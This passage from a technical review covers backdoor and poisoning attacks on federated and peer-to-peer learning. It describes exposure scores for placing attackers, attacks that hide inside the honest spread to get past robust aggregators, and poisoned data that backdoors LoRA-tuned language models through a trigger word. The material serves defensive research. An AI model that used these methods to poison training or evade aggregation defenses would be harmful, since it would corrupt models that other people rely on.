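Pan and Tang tested the equation on real backdoors in networks of 20 nodes that used plain averaging. They assumed a decay rate of 30%, ranked the nodes by predicted backdoor strength, and compared this ranking with the ranking by measured attack success rate. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau averaged 0.49 for a network that classified sentences from medical abstracts and 0.68 for one that recognized traffic signs. If no nodes are tied, the equation ordered about 75% of node pairs correctly in the first case and 84% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. The equation is therefore a fair guide to which nodes will suffer most, but comparing rankings can't show whether the predicted strengths are right.

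One reason for the errors is that honest training doesn't remove a fixed percentage of a backdoor in each round. Pan and Tang acknowledge that the real process in a deep network is complex and nonlinear, and say they chose a constant decay rate to keep the mathematics manageable. The rate also depends on the attack. Pan and Tang cite an earlier one that hides the backdoor in weights that honest training rarely changes, for which the decay rate would be close to zero.

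The poison's decay also depends on the honest nodes' data. Syros and colleagues found that their backdoor was more successful when the nodes' data differed greatly. They explain that fewer honest nodes then had enough correctly labeled examples of the targeted category to correct the error. Broken links, which made honest nodes miss some of their neighbors' updates, also usually helped the attack early in training, but the difference disappeared once the models had become accurate.

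A backdoor's strength also differs from its success rate. A classifier chooses a single label, so a weak backdoor may have no visible effect until it is strong enough to change that choice. As Pan and Tang let attackers send larger updates, the success rate rose abruptly in the traffic-sign network and gradually in the text classifier. A backdoor with a strength of 0.20 at node C could therefore be harmless in one kind of model and work in another.

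Finally, W is fixed in the equation, but if nodes reject or shrink suspicious models, the weights change from round to round depending on what the attackers send.

### A score for the attacker's position

Which nodes an attacker controls can matter a great deal in a network without a server, but it doesn't matter when there is one, because the server's average reaches every node in one step. An attacker who can capture five of 50 nodes has about 2.1 million possible sets to choose from. Testing one set directly means training the whole network twice, with and without the attack, and then repeating both runs from other random starting points.

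Gabrielli and Tolomei propose a score that needs no training, only the mixing matrix. It uses the powers of W. The entry of W² in row i and column k is the weight that reaches node i from node k in exactly two rounds, added up over all routes. In the line of three honest nodes described earlier, the one-ninth of C's model that reached A in the second averaging is an entry of W². W³ does the same for three rounds, and so on. The score for a set of bad nodes over T rounds is

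Φ_T = (1 / number of honest nodes) × Σ_(i honest) Σ_(k bad) [W + W² + … + W^T]_ik

This is the average honest node's total exposure to bad nodes. The underlying model closely resembles Pan and Tang's equation. Both combine mixing with fresh injections in each round, but this model has no decay and stops after T rounds.

In the line A–B–C–D, for example, a single attacker scores 0.43 over three rounds at A, which is at the end of the line, and 0.68 at B, which has two neighbors. An attacker with two nodes scores 1.41 with A and C but only 1.26 with B and C, even though B and C are the two best-connected nodes. Because B and C are neighbors, they send much of their weight to each other, where it doesn't help the attacker.

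The same reasoning holds for any network with Metropolis weights. Every column of W adds up to 1, so each node's model gets a total weight of 1 in every round, including the weight it gives itself. Over T rounds, the models of m bad nodes get a total weight of mT, wherever those nodes are in the network. Their score depends only on how much of that weight is wasted in the bad nodes' own averages.

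A poisoned node's position can keep most of its weight from reaching other nodes. Suppose the node's only neighbor is a hub with nine links. The hub gives the node a weight of 1/10, and the other 9/10 stays with the node. If the hub is the poisoned node instead, and none of its neighbors has more links than it does, 9/10 of its weight goes to its neighbors and 1/10 stays with the hub.

To find a high-scoring set of bad nodes, Gabrielli and Tolomei start with an empty set and keep adding whichever node raises the score most. Then they try swapping each chosen node for each unchosen one until no swap raises the score. This doesn't guarantee the best possible set, but when they compared their sets with 5,000 random ones on each of six kinds of topology, theirs always scored at the extreme high end.

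### Hubs, distance and exposure compared

Earlier researchers chose attackers' positions by simpler rules. Syros and colleagues used centrality measures, which rank nodes one at a time by how important their position is. They simulated 60 nodes, three of them bad, and compared random placement with four measures:

- Degree, the number of links.
- Effective network size, which is high for a node whose neighbors have few links among themselves, so that it acts as a bridge between groups.
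- PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages and which counts a link for more if it comes from an important node.
- The clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a node's neighbors that are linked to each other.

The attackers poisoned half their data and scaled up their updates tenfold. When the models were 90% to 93% accurate on clean inputs, attackers chosen by degree, effective network size or PageRank were generally about twice as successful as attackers chosen at random. Once accuracy reached 97%, the attack was highly successful wherever the attackers were. Good placement mainly made the attack succeed sooner, which matters if training stops early.

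Syros and colleagues conclude that scale-free networks are the most vulnerable because an attacker can capture the hubs. But their scale-free network also had the most links, which help poison spread, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hubs from the effect of extra links. It had 576 links, compared with 360 in the small-world network (mostly local links with some shortcuts) and 166 in the random one. Attack success eventually reached about 99% in all three.

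Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, tried placing attackers far apart. Their method assigns each node a region containing its nearest nodes. It picks the first attacker at random, then repeatedly adds the node whose region overlaps least with the regions of the attackers already chosen. A second version may then move each attacker to a more central neighbor. The researchers tested both versions on networks of 25 nodes that classified pictures of clothing. Five of the nodes were attackers, which distorted their own training images to lower accuracy across the network.

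The most damaging placement of attackers depended on the network. In a geometric network, where nodes link to others within a certain physical distance, as radios do, spread-out attackers cut honest nodes' accuracy to 20.6% and randomly placed ones to 21.4%. Attackers with the highest eigenvector centrality, which counts a node as central if its neighbors are central, cut it only to 34.3%. In a network with hubs, those central attackers did the most damage, cutting accuracy to 19.3%, compared with 21.1% for randomly placed ones. In networks with random links, placement made little difference because all nodes had similar numbers of links and lay close together.

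Piaseczny and colleagues also argue mathematically that eigenvector centrality is not the best guide for an attacker. This argument is weaker than their experiments because the proof assumes that every node has the same number of links. In a connected network of that kind, all nodes have the same eigenvector centrality, so the proof can't show that picking the most central nodes is a mistake.

Gabrielli and Tolomei compared these approaches with their exposure score. They trained classifiers of handwritten digits for 30 rounds on networks of 50 nodes, five of them attackers. Nodes had four to five links on average in every topology, so differences in density explain little of the result. Each attacker added a white square to 20% of its images and relabeled them as 0, but otherwise trained honestly and didn't scale its updates. The table gives the average attack success rate among honest nodes,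 in percent, over five runs.

| Topology | Random | Most links | Eigenvector centrality | Spread out | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of tight groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 26.9 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Tight groups with more links between them | 41.4 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Scale-free | 19.7 | 49.6 | 39.2 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Communities with hubs | 27.2 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Core–periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
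| Geometric | 32.3 | 29.3 | 14.7 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

Placement made the largest difference in the core–periphery network, which has a densely linked core of ten nodes and a sparse periphery of 40. Choosing the five bad nodes by exposure score instead of at random raised the backdoor's success from 17.0% to 60.6%, with no other change to the attack. The averages come from only five runs and are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way for random placement and six for placement by exposure score, but the gap is much larger. In an untargeted attack on the same kind of network, better placement increased the loss of accuracy from 13.1 to 20.8 points. The advantage also persisted against a robust aggregator.

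These tests favor the attacker in some respects, because the attacker knows every link, can capture any node, and faces a network that never changes. When Piaseczny and colleagues made nodes and links fail at random after the attackers were in place, carefully chosen positions lost much of their advantage. In the network with hubs, random placement did the most lasting damage in all but the mildest of these failure tests.

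### Why no centrality measure works everywhere

A centrality measure rates each node separately, but the damage depends on the whole set of attackers. This matters little unless the network's important nodes are close together. In a geometric network, the nodes with the most links tend to lie in the same crowded area. Five attackers there mostly expose one another and the same few honest nodes to the poison, and little of it may reach the rest of the network in 30 rounds. Eigenvector centrality makes this worse because having central neighbors raises a node's score. On the geometric network in the table, choosing attackers by eigenvector centrality worked less than half as well as choosing them at random.

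Keeping attackers apart reduces the weight they waste on each other, but the spread-out method doesn't account for how much influence each one has. In a network with hubs, it often picks nodes at the edge, which waste a lot of weight on themselves. The exposure score accounts for both kinds of waste, which explains why it was the best or nearly the best choice in all six networks. The spread-out method beat it in one network, by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error.

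An attacker's position matters less over time. In a connected network with Metropolis weights, every entry of W^t approaches 1/n as t grows, where n is the number of nodes. After enough rounds, each further round adds the same exposure whichever nodes are bad, so the only advantage of a good position is the extra exposure from earlier rounds. This fits the finding by Syros and colleagues that attackers' positions mattered early but not late. Poison also had less distance to travel in their networks. In the small-world network, nodes had 12 links on average and were typically fewer than two links apart.

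When honest training weakens the backdoor, position can affect how much poison a node ends up with as well as how soon it arrives. In the line of four with 20% decay, D stayed at 0.11 however long the process ran. Decay probably made little difference in Syros and colleagues' main tests, because the attackers scaled their updates tenfold and injected so much poison. Position may have a lasting effect when attackers don't scale their updates. The exposure score would understate that effect because it has no decay term. It also counts every unit of exposure equally, even at a node where the backdoor already works nearly every time.

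### Where to place monitoring

Piaseczny and colleagues suggest that defenders concentrate monitoring on the nodes where attackers could do the most damage. Defenders can use the exposure score to find these nodes before training begins. Under Metropolis weights, W is symmetric, so the weight that reaches node i from node k over any number of rounds equals the weight that reaches k from i. The set of nodes that would expose the others most if it were malicious therefore also receives the most from the others. Checking incoming models at those nodes would protect the nodes that could spread the most poison, and would examine much of the poison that starts elsewhere. The symmetry disappears if nodes weight all models equally.

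Pan and Tang tested how much the placement of auditors matters. Auditors are nodes that test their neighbors' models for signs of a backdoor and average only the models they trust. Each network had 20 nodes, four of them auditors. When the other nodes average, they give 50% of the weight to their own model, 45% to the models of neighboring auditors and 5% to those of their remaining neighbors. In scale-free networks, Pan and Tang chose auditors from among the hubs and bridges. In networks without hubs, where every node has the same number of links, they considered only coverage, trying to give every node a neighboring auditor.

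With 30% bad nodes in a scale-free network, the backdoor in the text classifier succeeded 59.4% of the time without a defense, 28.8% with randomly placed auditors and 9.9% with well-placed ones. For traffic signs, the rates were 59.9%, 12.7% and 4.1%. Placement helped less reliably in the networks without hubs. For example, on traffic signs with 20% bad nodes, randomly placed auditors did slightly better, at 4.7% compared with 7.9%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which often varied by several points. Pan and Tang made sure that fewer than half of any auditor's neighbors were bad, which a real defender couldn't guarantee.

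Coverage matters because honest nodes can carry the backdoor to others. In the line of four with 20% decay, an auditor at B would receive the backdoor from A at full strength, 1. An auditor at D would receive it from C at a strength of only 0.20, which is harder to detect. If the auditor at D did detect it, it would cut off C, an honest node, and leave the attacker at A in place. A defender with few auditors may have to choose between placing them at hubs, where they limit the spread most, and placing them so that every node is within one link of an auditor.

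An attacker who knows where the auditors are can search the remaining nodes for the best positions. Gabrielli and Tolomei note that their search also works when only some nodes are available, so a defender can rerun it without the guarded nodes to see how much damage is still possible.

Calculating the score requires a map of the whole network, which peer-to-peer nodes don't normally have. Keeping the map secret may offer little protection by the end of training. In one test by Syros and colleagues, attackers who could see only 20% of the nodes eventually reached a success rate of 98%, compared with 99% for attackers who saw them all. Even random placement worked by then, so the final rates are weak evidence about the value of secrecy. When the nodes had similar data, attackers with the full map did consistently better earlier in training.

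## Robust averaging with a central server

In federated learning, the server's aggregation rule determines how much of a bad update every node receives. A large enough update can move a plain average anywhere. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove that no weighted sum of the updates can tolerate even one Byzantine node. A robust aggregator limits the influence of a minority of bad updates, usually by discounting those that lie far from the rest.

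### What makes an aggregator robust

Suppose five nodes each send an update for a single weight. Four honest nodes send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a bad one sends 10. The average of the honest updates is 1.05, but the average of all five is 2.84. The median, or middle value, is 1.1, which is only 0.05 from the honest average, and it would still be 1.1 if the bad node had sent a million.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a definition that makes this precise for updates of any size. An aggregator F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates x_1, …, x_n and every group S that contains n − f of them,

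‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (1/|S|) Σ_(i in S) ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²

Here f is the number of bad nodes the server is designed to tolerate, |S| is the size of the group, x̄_S is its average, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The left side is the squared distance from the aggregator's output to the group's average. The right side is κ times the group's variance, which measures how far its members typically lie from that average. The server can't identify which n − f updates are honest, so the bound must hold for every group of that size. A smaller κ gives a stronger guarantee.

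In the example, the honest updates have a variance of 0.0125. The median's squared error is 0.0025, a fifth of that variance. The plain average has a squared error of about 3.2, or 256 times the variance. The attacker can raise this error without limit, so no value of κ fits the plain average.

No aggregator can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for five nodes with one bad. Suppose four nodes send 0 and one sends 1. If the 1 is bad, the honest nodes agree exactly, their variance is zero, and the aggregator must return 0. If instead the 1 is honest and one of the zeros is bad, the honest average is 1/4 and the variance is 3/16. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it must still return 0, which gives a squared error of 1/16, a third of the variance. If half the nodes send 0 and half send 1, and either half could be the honest one, the aggregator would have to return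 both values, so no rule has a breakdown point above one-half.

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) also applies the definition to networks without a server, where each node pulls models from random peers. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) uses a related definition for serverless networks that accounts for the weight of bad neighbors.

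### How the rules work

The coordinate-wise median repeats the example's calculation for every weight. The server sorts the values it received for the first weight and takes the middle one, then does the same for each of the other weights. The result is usually a combination of values that no single node sent.

The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. The server sorts the values, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. With f = 1 it drops 0.9 and 10 and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which gives 1.1. The trimmed mean uses more of the honest data than the median does, but the server has to choose f in advance. If more than f nodes are bad, some extreme values stay in.

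Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. It scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors, then returns the single update with the lowest score. Each value in the example has two such neighbors. The values 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05, and 10 scores about 157, so Krum returns either 1.0 or 1.1. It needs at least 2f + 3 nodes so that, even if f bad updates sit close together, their scores include distances to some honest ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a slightly altered version that works whenever fewer than half the nodes are bad.

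Krum's weakness is that it discards all but one update. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the effect on photographs of skin lesions from six medical centers. With no attacker present, a simple classifier reached 49.6% accuracy (averaged over the categories) under plain averaging with equal weights, and 23.2% under Krum. Multi-Krum, a variant, averages several of the best-scoring updates. In the example, the best four are the honest ones, so Multi-Krum returns exactly 1.05. On the skin photographs, the classifier reached 48.0% under Multi-Krum.

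The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For single numbers it is the ordinary median, so it also returns 1.1. For updates with more than one number, it differs from the coordinate-wise median because it treats each update as a single point. Each update pulls on the result equally strongly, however far away it is, whereas in a plain average the pull grows with distance. The geometric median has no direct formula, so the server approximates it by repeatedly taking weighted averages.

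Centered clipping starts from a reference point v, normally the result of the previous round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, define it as

new v = v + (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − v) × min(1, τ / ‖x_i − v‖)

The server takes each update's difference from a starting point v, shortens it to length τ if it is longer, and adds the average of these differences to v. If v is 1.0 and τ is 0.2, honest differences of −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 stay the same, and a bad node's difference of 9 shrinks to 0.2. The average is 0.08, so the result is 1.08. With n nodes, one node can't shift the result of a step by more than τ/n, here 0.04, however large its update is. How well this works depends on choosing a sensible τ and a good starting point.

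FLTrust doesn't rely on a majority at all. The server keeps a small clean dataset and trains on it in every round to produce an update of its own. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set out the remaining steps:

1. For each node's update, the server calculates the cosine of the angle between it and the server's update. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at a right angle.
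2. Negative cosines become zero. The result is the node's trust score.
3. The server rescales every node's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

An update that points away from the server's own update gets no weight, and sending a very large update gives an attacker no advantage. This works even if most nodes are bad, provided that the trusted data resemble the nodes' data. Such data may be easy to get for a company that can pay people to write sample text, but a group of hospitals would first have to agree on whose patients are representative of all their patients.

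### What the rules assume and cost

The table compares the rules for n nodes and updates with d weights. The κ columns come from Allouah and colleagues' formulas, which omit constant factors, so only large differences between rules are meaningful.

| Rule | Nodes needed if f are bad | Computing work | κ, 10% bad | κ, 40% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | more than 2f | n × d | 1.3 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | more than 2f | n × d × log n | 0.14 | 6 |
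| Krum | at least 2f + 3 | n² × d | 1.1 | 3 |
| Geometric median | more than 2f | n × d per pass | 1.3 | 9 |
| Centered clipping | at least 10f for the proof | n × d per pass | – | – |
| FLTrust | no limit, but needs clean data | n × d | – | – |
| Lower bound for any rule | more than 2f | – | 0.13 | 2 |

As bad nodes become rarer, κ approaches zero for the trimmed mean but stays near 1 for the median, the geometric median and Krum. These three can be wrong even when every node is honest, because the middle of a lopsided set of values isn't its average. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits on 16 honest nodes. Each digit was half as common as the one before, and each node worked from one image at a time. The median and the geometric median reached at most 75% accuracy, because the two most common digits made up 75% of the data and the rules ignored the rest.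 Centered clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited to 75%.

Centered clipping has the weakest proof, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. The proof holds only when at most 10% of nodes are bad, and the constant in its error bound is 4,000, so the bound can be hundreds of times larger than the honest nodes' variance. Karimireddy and colleagues note that they didn't try to improve these constants.

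Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy an attack must cost when the honest nodes all draw their data from the same source. If each of n nodes has N examples and a share α of the nodes is bad, the error in the learned weights is roughly

(1/√N) × (α + 1/√n)

The trimmed mean achieves this for strongly convex problems, in which the error has a single minimum and curves upward in every direction from it, and no algorithm can do substantially better. With 100 nodes and 10% of them bad, the two terms in the brackets are both 0.1, so the attack about doubles the error. With 10,000 nodes and the same share of bad ones, the second term falls to 0.01 but the first stays at 0.1. Adding nodes therefore doesn't reduce the attack's effect unless the share of bad ones falls, though adding data to each node does. These guarantees are weaker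 in practice because real nodes' data differ. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing aggregators, includes steps that make honest updates more alike before the server combines them.

Zhang and colleagues found that the median, the geometric median and Krum took between 15 and 53 times as long as plain averaging on a small digit classifier. Krum scales worst because it compares every pair of updates, which means 45 comparisons for ten nodes and 19,900 for 200. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a system that aggregates updates without revealing them to any one server, has to make these comparisons under cryptographic protection, and its delays with Krum became prohibitive in large networks.

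Most of these rules also weaken privacy, because they require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Karimireddy and colleagues say that centered clipping is compatible with secure aggregation, since the server needs only the sum of the clipped differences. The system would still need a way to stop a bad node from skipping the clipping.

### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

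An attacker gains little by sending 10. Suppose the bad node instead sends 1.2, the same value as one of the honest nodes. The five values are now 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2, and none looks suspicious. The median and trimmed mean are both still 1.1, while the honest average is 1.05. The plain average is 1.08, so both defenses give a result further from the honest average here than using no defense would.

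An error of 0.05 hardly matters in one round, but it can add up over many. Suppose training has nearly finished and the honest updates are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, which average zero with the same spread as before. If a bad node sends 0.15 every round, the median is always 0.05. After 100 rounds, that bias alone would have moved the weight by 5, more than 30 times the largest honest update.

Honest training does push back once a weight leaves its best value. If the push in each round is 1% of the distance from that value, the drift stops at a distance of 5, where push and bias cancel out. If it is 0.1%, the drift stops only at 50. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any rule that treats each round's updates as an anonymous batch, there are problems on which the final error is at least of the order of

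δσ²/μ

where δ is the share of bad nodes, σ² the variance of honest gradients and μ the strength of the push back toward the best value. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median are all rules of this kind, and running them for longer doesn't remove the error.

Two attacks, by Baruch and colleagues in 2019 and by Xie and colleagues in 2020, defeated early robust averaging rules. In the first, bad nodes estimate the average and standard deviation of the honest updates for each weight, then send a value slightly to one side of the average. Some honest updates lie further from the average, so a rule that discards extremes discards those instead. In the second, the bad nodes send a small multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed. Most rules guarantee only that the result lies near the honest average. Late in training, that average is close to zero compared with the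 spread of the updates, so a result slightly on the opposite side of zero still counts as near and moves the model backward.

Malkani tested an attack of the first kind on heart-disease records from four hospitals, one of them bad. The bad hospital shifted every weight by one standard deviation. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 0.3 points under plain averaging with equal weights, 9.5 points under the median and 8.6 points under the geometric median. Most of this loss was not visible in the average over all hospitals, by which the attack was the mildest of those tested. The model was a simple logistic regression, but the result matches the arithmetic above, in which a rule that follows the middle of the ranking is easy to shift.

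### Momentum

These attacks need honest updates to be noisy. Each node computes its gradient from a small random batch of examples, so honest nodes disagree by chance, and the attacker hides in the disagreement. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce it by having every node send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

new average = (1 − β) × latest gradient + β × old average

With β = 0.9, the running average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Chance errors in one round tend to cancel those in another, so the variance among honest nodes falls to a tenth or less, and their spread shrinks by a factor of three or more. Honest values that ranged from −0.15 to 0.15 now stay within about 0.05 of zero, so a bad node that keeps sending 0.15 becomes an outlier. It can still push the result in one direction, but only about a third as hard as before. Higher values of β weaken this push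 further, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with a suitable β and learning rate, training converges despite the attack.

In their experiments, 25 nodes trained an image classifier. Five of them were bad in most tests, and 11 were bad in the tests of Xie and colleagues' attack. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centered clipping, lost considerable accuracy under Baruch and colleagues' attack. Momentum generally improved all of the rules, and centered clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training with no attacker. Some of these results are based on only two repetitions.

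Momentum works only if the server can identify who sent each update. If the bad nodes could change identity every round, the same lower bound would apply to every algorithm, even those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which is easy for hospitals but impossible in an open network. A phone that takes part once every several weeks also has no recent gradients to average. Momentum removes only random differences between updates. If one hospital's patients are different, its updates will differ in the same direction every round, and averaging over time won't bring them closer to the others.

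### Why a backdoor can survive

All the guarantees above concern the error on honest nodes' data. Those data contain no triggered inputs, so a model can meet every guarantee and still have a backdoor.

An attacker also has more room to hide a backdoor than the single-weight example suggests. A LoRA adapter for one large matrix has about 131,000 numbers. If the honest updates for each number vary as much as they did in the example, a typical honest update lies at a distance of about 40 from the honest average. An attacker who shifts every number by just 0.05, raising or lowering each one to suit the backdoor, moves the adapter a distance of 18, which is well within the honest spread.

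Honest training also resists a backdoor less than it resists a loss of accuracy. When an attack makes the model worse at its ordinary task, honest gradients point back toward the better weights. A backdoor that does not change ordinary answers produces no error on honest data for those gradients to correct, although continued training slowly overwrites it. In the lower bound, this means μ is close to zero in the backdoor's direction, so a small bias can build up for a long time. This is an inference, since the bound is about accuracy, and Karimireddy and colleagues set backdoors aside as a separate, open problem.

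### How the rules compare in tests

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing 17 defenses against 15 attacks on two image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small color photographs (CIFAR-10). They trained with either one gradient step or several between averages, and divided the data among the nodes either evenly or unevenly, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table shows average accuracy under eight model-poisoning attacks and average attack success under the other seven, mostly backdoors, both in percent.

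| Rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Attack success, digits | Attack success, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| Centered clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 | 74.1 | 59.8 |
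| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

With no attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on the digits and 71.2% on the photographs. FLTrust came close to these figures under attack. In a separate test on the digits, its accuracy fell by about 1% as the number of bad nodes rose from 5 to 24 out of 50, while Krum's fell by about 35%. Krum's guarantee requires at least 51 nodes when 24 are bad, so it did not cover that case.

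Rules that preserved accuracy did not necessarily stop backdoors. On the photographs, the geometric median had the highest ordinary accuracy of all the rules under the backdoor attacks, at 75.5%, yet the attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time. Krum cut their success rate to 9.0%, about what chance would give with ten categories, but its ordinary accuracy was only 61.8%. Krum probably stopped more of the attacks because it rejects a backdoored update whole, whereas the median and the trimmed mean are calculated separately for each weight and can keep parts of the update. FLTrust's weaker results on the photographs make sense because a node that trains on both its ordinary task and a backdoor sends an update that points mostly in the right direction, so it gets a good trust score.

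These averages depend heavily on settings. Centered clipping barely improved on plain averaging here, although Karimireddy and colleagues found it the best rule in nearly all their experiments and Malkani judged it the best compromise for small groups of hospitals. Malkani chose the clipping length τ separately for each dataset, and the best values differed by a factor of more than 30. An operator would need clean validation data to choose τ this way.

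Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested Krum on language models in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. Ten nodes fine-tuned LoRA adapters for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two models from 2023 with seven billion weights each, to answer factual questions. None of the nodes was malicious, but some had unknowingly picked up poisoned examples. In one version of the experiment, the trigger was the word "Firstly".

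When a tenth of the examples on four of the ten nodes were poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 60% of the time without a defense. Krum kept that rate near zero as long as fewer than half the nodes had poisoned data, though it lowered ordinary accuracy by one or two points. Krum failed once most nodes had poisoned data, because the most central update was then likely to be poisoned. A defense that applies rules such as the median to a mix of real and artificial updates failed with even fewer affected nodes, and the backdoor's success rose steadily as their number grew.

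When 2% of the examples on every node were poisoned, the backdoor succeeded over 70% of the time under plain averaging. Robust aggregators work on the assumption that most updates are clean, but an attacker can break that assumption without controlling any node by planting poisoned examples in a popular public source.

### Networks with very few nodes

Hospital networks are often too small for these rules. With four hospitals, one of them bad, Krum cannot be used because it needs at least five, and the trimmed mean averages the middle two values, so it is identical to the median. If two of the four are bad, none of these rules works. With six hospitals, Krum can tolerate one bad member but not two.

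Malkani's study, which comprises 54,214 training runs on three medical datasets, also shows that the number of attacking nodes can be a poor measure of the threat when a robust rule gives more weight to nodes with more data, as federated averaging does. A weighted median, for example, sorts the values and picks the one at which the running total of the weights passes one-half. In the skin-lesion data, one of the six centers held 53.4% of the images, so the weighted median always picked that center's value, and the other five had no effect even when every center was honest. When the largest center attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

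The unweighted rules did much better. They lost 11 to 13 points when the largest center attacked, but Malkani retrained the models without that center and found that most of the loss, 7.5 to 10.4 points, came from no longer having its honest data. The attacks themselves accounted for only 2.3 to 3.8 points, excluding attacks that hide within the normal variation among honest centers.

Malkani recommends that the server count nodes equally when it selects or trims updates, then weight the remaining updates by dataset size. Doing this with the trimmed mean limited the damage from the largest center's attack to 3.0 points, compared with 25.1 for the weighted median.

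## Robust averaging between neighbors

In a network without a server, each node has few models to compare, as in a small hospital network. A node with four neighbors can compare only five models, including its own, even if the network has a thousand members. The number of bad neighbors is also usually unknown.

### What changes without a server

The contamination rate is the share of nodes that are bad. It can be low over the whole network (the global rate) and high among one node's neighbors (the local rate). If two nodes in a ring of 20 are bad, the global rate is 10%, but an honest node whose two neighbors are the bad ones has a local rate of 100%. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, call the global rate irrelevant. The damage depends on how much weight honest nodes give to bad neighbors, so one bad node with heavy links to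 everyone can do more damage than many bad nodes with a few light links.

A bad node can also send each neighbor a different model, pulling honest nodes in opposite directions so that they never agree. With a central server, all nodes receive the same result even when bad updates mislead the server. He and colleagues built an attack called Dissensus that drives honest nodes apart. The bad node works out which way an honest node's other neighbors are pulling it, then sends a model that pulls the opposite way. Under plain averaging, this can cancel the other neighbors' pull exactly, so the honest node learns nothing from its neighbors.

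No rule can help if the bad nodes cut the honest ones off from one another. In the line A–B–C, a bad B controls everything A and C learn about each other. Guarantees for peer-to-peer learning therefore assume that the honest nodes would stay connected if the bad ones disappeared.

The obvious defense is for each node to combine its neighbors' models with an aggregator designed for a server. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested this on handwritten digits in a network of 20 nodes, four of them malicious, where every node had ten neighbors. Without an attack, the highest error among honest nodes was between 10% and 14%. Under the most damaging attack, it was 66% with the median, 87% with the trimmed mean, and about 90% with Krum and with a version of FLTrust that uses the node's own model as the trusted one. Krum and the trimmed mean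 had these high errors even though the nodes knew how many of their neighbors were malicious.

Some of these rules fail even when every node is honest. He and colleagues built a "dumbbell" network, in which a single link joins two tightly connected groups. One group had only pictures of the digits 0 to 4, and the other had only 5 to 9. Plain averaging carried knowledge across the link, but nodes in the first group that used the trimmed mean or the geometric median reached only 50% accuracy. The node at each end of the link receives many models from its own group and only one from the other, which looks like an outlier, so the rule in effect discards it.

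Giving both groups the same mix of data didn't fully solve this. In a test on small color photographs, averaging the models within each group produced a model with over 80% accuracy, but averaging the models from all nodes produced one with less than 30%. The two groups had reached different solutions that don't work when averaged together.

### ClippedGossip

He and colleagues' own rule, ClippedGossip, is centered clipping with each node's own model as the reference point:

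new x_i = x_i + Σ_j w_ij × (x_j − x_i) × min(1, τ_i / ‖x_j − x_i‖)

As in the server's version, node i shortens any difference longer than τ_i to length τ_i. Suppose a node holds the value 5 and gives a weight of 1/4 to itself and to each of three neighbors. Two honest neighbors send 5.4 and 4.8, and a bad one sends 100. A plain average would be 28.8. If τ is 0.5, the differences are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5 (shortened from 95), and the new value is 5.175. The bad neighbor can't move the node's value by more than 0.125 in one round, whatever it sends.

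This rule reduces an unusual model's influence but never removes it entirely, which is why ClippedGossip spread knowledge between the two groups in the dumbbell network as well as plain averaging did.

The difficulty is choosing τ. If it is too small, nodes learn little from honest neighbors whose data differ from theirs, and if it is too large, bad neighbors pull hard. He and colleagues' proof uses the value

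τ_i² = (1/δ_i) × Σ_(honest j) w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖²

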